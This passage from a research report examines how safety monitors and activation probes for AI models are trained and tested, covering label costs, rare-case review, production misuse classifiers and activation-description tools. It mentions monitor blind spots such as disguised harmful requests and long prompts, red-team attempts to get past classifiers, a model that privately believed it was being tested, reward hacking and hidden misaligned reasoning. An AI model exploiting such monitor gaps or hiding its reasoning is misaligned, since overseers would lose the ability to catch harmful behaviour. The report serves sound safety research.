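where n is the number of examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k sets its steepness. When n equals m, the fraction is half of U − L, so the probe has made half of its eventual gain. Checkervarty calls m the half-gain size. Its median was 22 examples for high stakes, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instructions.

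One possible explanation is that instruction-following is harder to learn. To test this, Checkervarty trained probes for each kind of conversation in three ways: on examples of that kind alone, on the full mixture of kinds, and on the mixture without that kind. It also trained probes on a single kind and tested them on all the others. The table shows typical results with generated examples.

| Measure | High stakes | Harmful replies | Instructions |
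|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size with examples of the same kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Mixed examples needed to match one of the same kind (R) | about 1 | about 2 | about 5 |
| Share of the gain that remains without the same kind | 95% | 90% | about 67% |
| AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others (T) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Within a single kind, the three concepts need similar numbers of examples. They differ mainly in coverage, which is how much examples of one kind help with the others. Stakes seem to produce much the same signal in a medical record as in a chatbot conversation, whereas examples of needless refusals do little to help a probe recognise a contradicted document. On a log scale, coverage accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instructions and the other concepts, or 66% when real conversations replace the generated ones.

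A builder can estimate coverage before seeing any live traffic. The steps are to list the K kinds of conversation that the concept includes, generate some examples of each, and measure T on those examples. A rough estimate of R is then

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

If examples transfer perfectly, T is 1 and so is R. If they don't transfer at all, T is 0.5 and R equals K, so each kind needs its own full set. For instructions, T was 0.80 and K was 6, so the formula gives an R of 3, but the measured value was about 5. With real conversations, T was 0.59, so the formula gives 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. The formula was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 kinds with real conversations and for 8 of 13 with generated ones. But a builder can't measure transfer to a kind of conversation that nobody listed.

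These small numbers may understate how many labels a monitor needs. Checkervarty used between 290 and 1,908 real labelled conversations for each concept to decide when to stop training, so even the probes trained on generated examples depended on some real labels. The study also reports only AUROCs, and a probe may need many more examples before it works at a very low false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues' larger lie detectors were still improving with more than 100,000 transcripts.

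### Which ways of generating data helped

Describing the expected conversations to the generator helped most. A paragraph listing the kinds of conversation raised the AUROC for instructions by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators, compared with a prompt that only defined the concept. The gain was 0.03 to 0.11 for high stakes and at most 0.03 for harmful replies, where the simpler prompt already worked fairly well. When a language model was given real examples of one kind and wrote the prompts itself, the AUROC for that kind rose by as much as 0.23.

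Other methods helped less consistently. Checkervarty had language models search for conversations that a probe got wrong and added these to its training data. This raised the AUROC by 0.12 for instructions, 0.05 for high stakes and less than 0.01 for harmful replies, but never beat the best training set from an ordinary prompt. Combining the output of several generators improved results for high stakes, made no difference for harmful replies and worsened them for instructions. Filtering the examples by wording or format had no effect.

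The choice of generator mattered a great deal for instructions. With 590 examples and the detailed prompt, the AUROC was 0.93 for the best generator and 0.71 for the worst. The ranking of the generators changed from one concept to another, so a builder can't assume that the best generator for one concept will be the best for the next.

Kirch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, also found that the effect of the generation method "varies greatly by behaviour". According to Checkervarty's summary, the method matters more for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response than for those defined by its surface form. This is discouraging for safety monitoring, because many of the behaviours it is meant to detect, including deception, depend on intent.

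Adding more generated examples also improves a probe only up to a point. Probes trained on real conversations of the right kind reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated conversations of the same kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. The generated conversations differ from real ones in some way that more of the same examples won't correct.

### Finding real cases

A few real examples can therefore help a lot. McKenzie and colleagues continued training their probe on examples from the same sources as the test data, and 32 of them were enough for a clear improvement. Sixteen of those were high-stakes, and that many are easy to find when high-stakes conversations are common. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 10,000, finding 16 examples means reviewing about 160,000 randomly chosen transcripts.

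If one case in 10,000 is unsafe, finding 100 unsafe cases takes about a million random reviews. At two minutes per review, that is about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 18 people. Chen and colleagues' calibration with 1% of their labels used about 3,100 unsafe cases, and finding that many at this base rate would take 31 million random reviews. Tracking a model's overall error rate takes far fewer labels, because methods such as prediction-powered monitoring can use any reviewed case, safe or unsafe.

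A label-free detector can shorten the search by choosing which transcripts people read. Suppose reviewers read only the most unusual 1% of transcripts, and this 1% contains 20% of the bad cases. Bad cases are then twenty times as common in the queue as in the traffic, or one in 500, and finding 100 takes 50,000 reviews. In general, if b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the share of transcripts flagged, then

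reviews needed = 100 × f / (b × c).

The table compares this queue with random review and with a probe as good as McKenzie and colleagues' probe was at flagging high-stakes cases.

| How reviewers choose transcripts | Bad cases caught | Reviews needed | Transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Label-free score, top 1% | 20% | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Probe trained on generated examples, top 1% | 43% | about 23,000 | about 2,300,000 |

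The last column shows that the queue saves reviewing time but needs more traffic. To give reviewers 100 bad cases, the operator has to run the label-free score on 5 million transcripts, which contain 500 bad cases. The score misses the other 400 because they look normal. If the operator trains a probe on the 100 that reviewers find, the probe may learn to recognise only bad behaviour that looks unusual. Similarly, the reward-hacking detector that Jiang and colleagues trained on successful cheats failed to recognise unsuccessful ones. Building the queue with a probe trained on generated examples has the same drawback, except that the cases it misses are the kinds the generated examples don't cover.

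Operators can look for missed cases by also reviewing some unflagged transcripts, but this reveals little when the behaviour is rare. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). That would be nearly 1,500 missed cases among the 4.95 million unflagged transcripts, when the actual number in this example is 400.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter more when bad cases are rare. If they wrongly mark 1% of harmless transcripts as bad, the queue of 50,000 will have about 500 false labels alongside the 100 true ones. If a second reviewer with the same error rate and independent mistakes checked just those 600 transcripts, about 5 false labels would remain. Among a million random transcripts, the first review would produce about 10,000 false labels, and the second would still leave about 100, as many as the true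 ones.

### Monitors in production

Companies that run misuse monitors avoid most of this search by writing or generating the harmful examples. For Google's monitor for cyber attack requests, security experts collected and labelled short harmful requests and harmless questions that resemble them. The longer conversations, both harmful and harmless, are synthetic. Ordinary examples come partly from random user traffic, which needs little labelling because almost all of it is harmless.

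The table gives error rates from Kramár and colleagues for the probe they selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to do the same job.

| Test data | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
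| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short harmful requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that become harmful | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised harmful requests | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold by weighting each type of error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The weights reflect how rare real attacks are. When they sent the 8% of cases with the least certain probe scores to the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error fell below that of either monitor alone, although the margins of error are wide.

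A better probe design can sometimes replace labelled examples. A standard probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the harmful requests in very long ones. Adding long examples to its training data cut this to 1.3%, but training then took 22 times the resources. A different probe missed only 3% without any long examples. It scores short stretches of text separately and uses the highest score, so a long harmless passage can't dilute the score of a harmful one.

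Anthropic's monitor is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models generate its training conversations from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on about a quarter of these conversations and found that using more did not improve it. Labels from a larger classifier worked about as well as those from the generation process.

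The probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system blocks the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or 500 exchanges in a million. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, a million exchanges would include 100 harmful ones, so at most 100 of those 500 refusals would be correct.

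*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier version of the system, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Comparing the new system with that 0.38-point increase exaggerates the improvement in refusals, because Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The saving in computation is clearer, since the new system adds 3.5% as much computation as the older design did.

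Generated examples made these monitors cheaper to train but not to test. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past Anthropic's system, in about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious weakness. This is good evidence about determined attackers, but it doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system misses in ordinary use. Measuring that would require the expensive search described above.

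### Activations translated into text

A probe needs a new set of labels for each new behaviour. A tool that described a model's activations in words could reduce this need, because an operator could then search the descriptions for any behaviour that can be put into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents such a tool, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so training requires no labels.

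Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions pointed to cases where the model believed it was in a test but its output didn't mention this, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. Automated auditors did better with the tool than without it on a benchmark where they investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Some succeeded even without access to the model's training data. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a different tool that uses a single linear map at each layer to list the concepts a model represents there.

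These tools still need labels for testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool is trained for accurate reconstruction, not truthful description, so its descriptions can sound plausible and be wrong. An operator needs known cases to find out how often that happens. When the behaviour is rare, false alarms are as much of a problem for these tools as for any other monitor.

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises safety work that could pay off within 18 months, including monitors for misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains the concern that more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey thinks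 this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.
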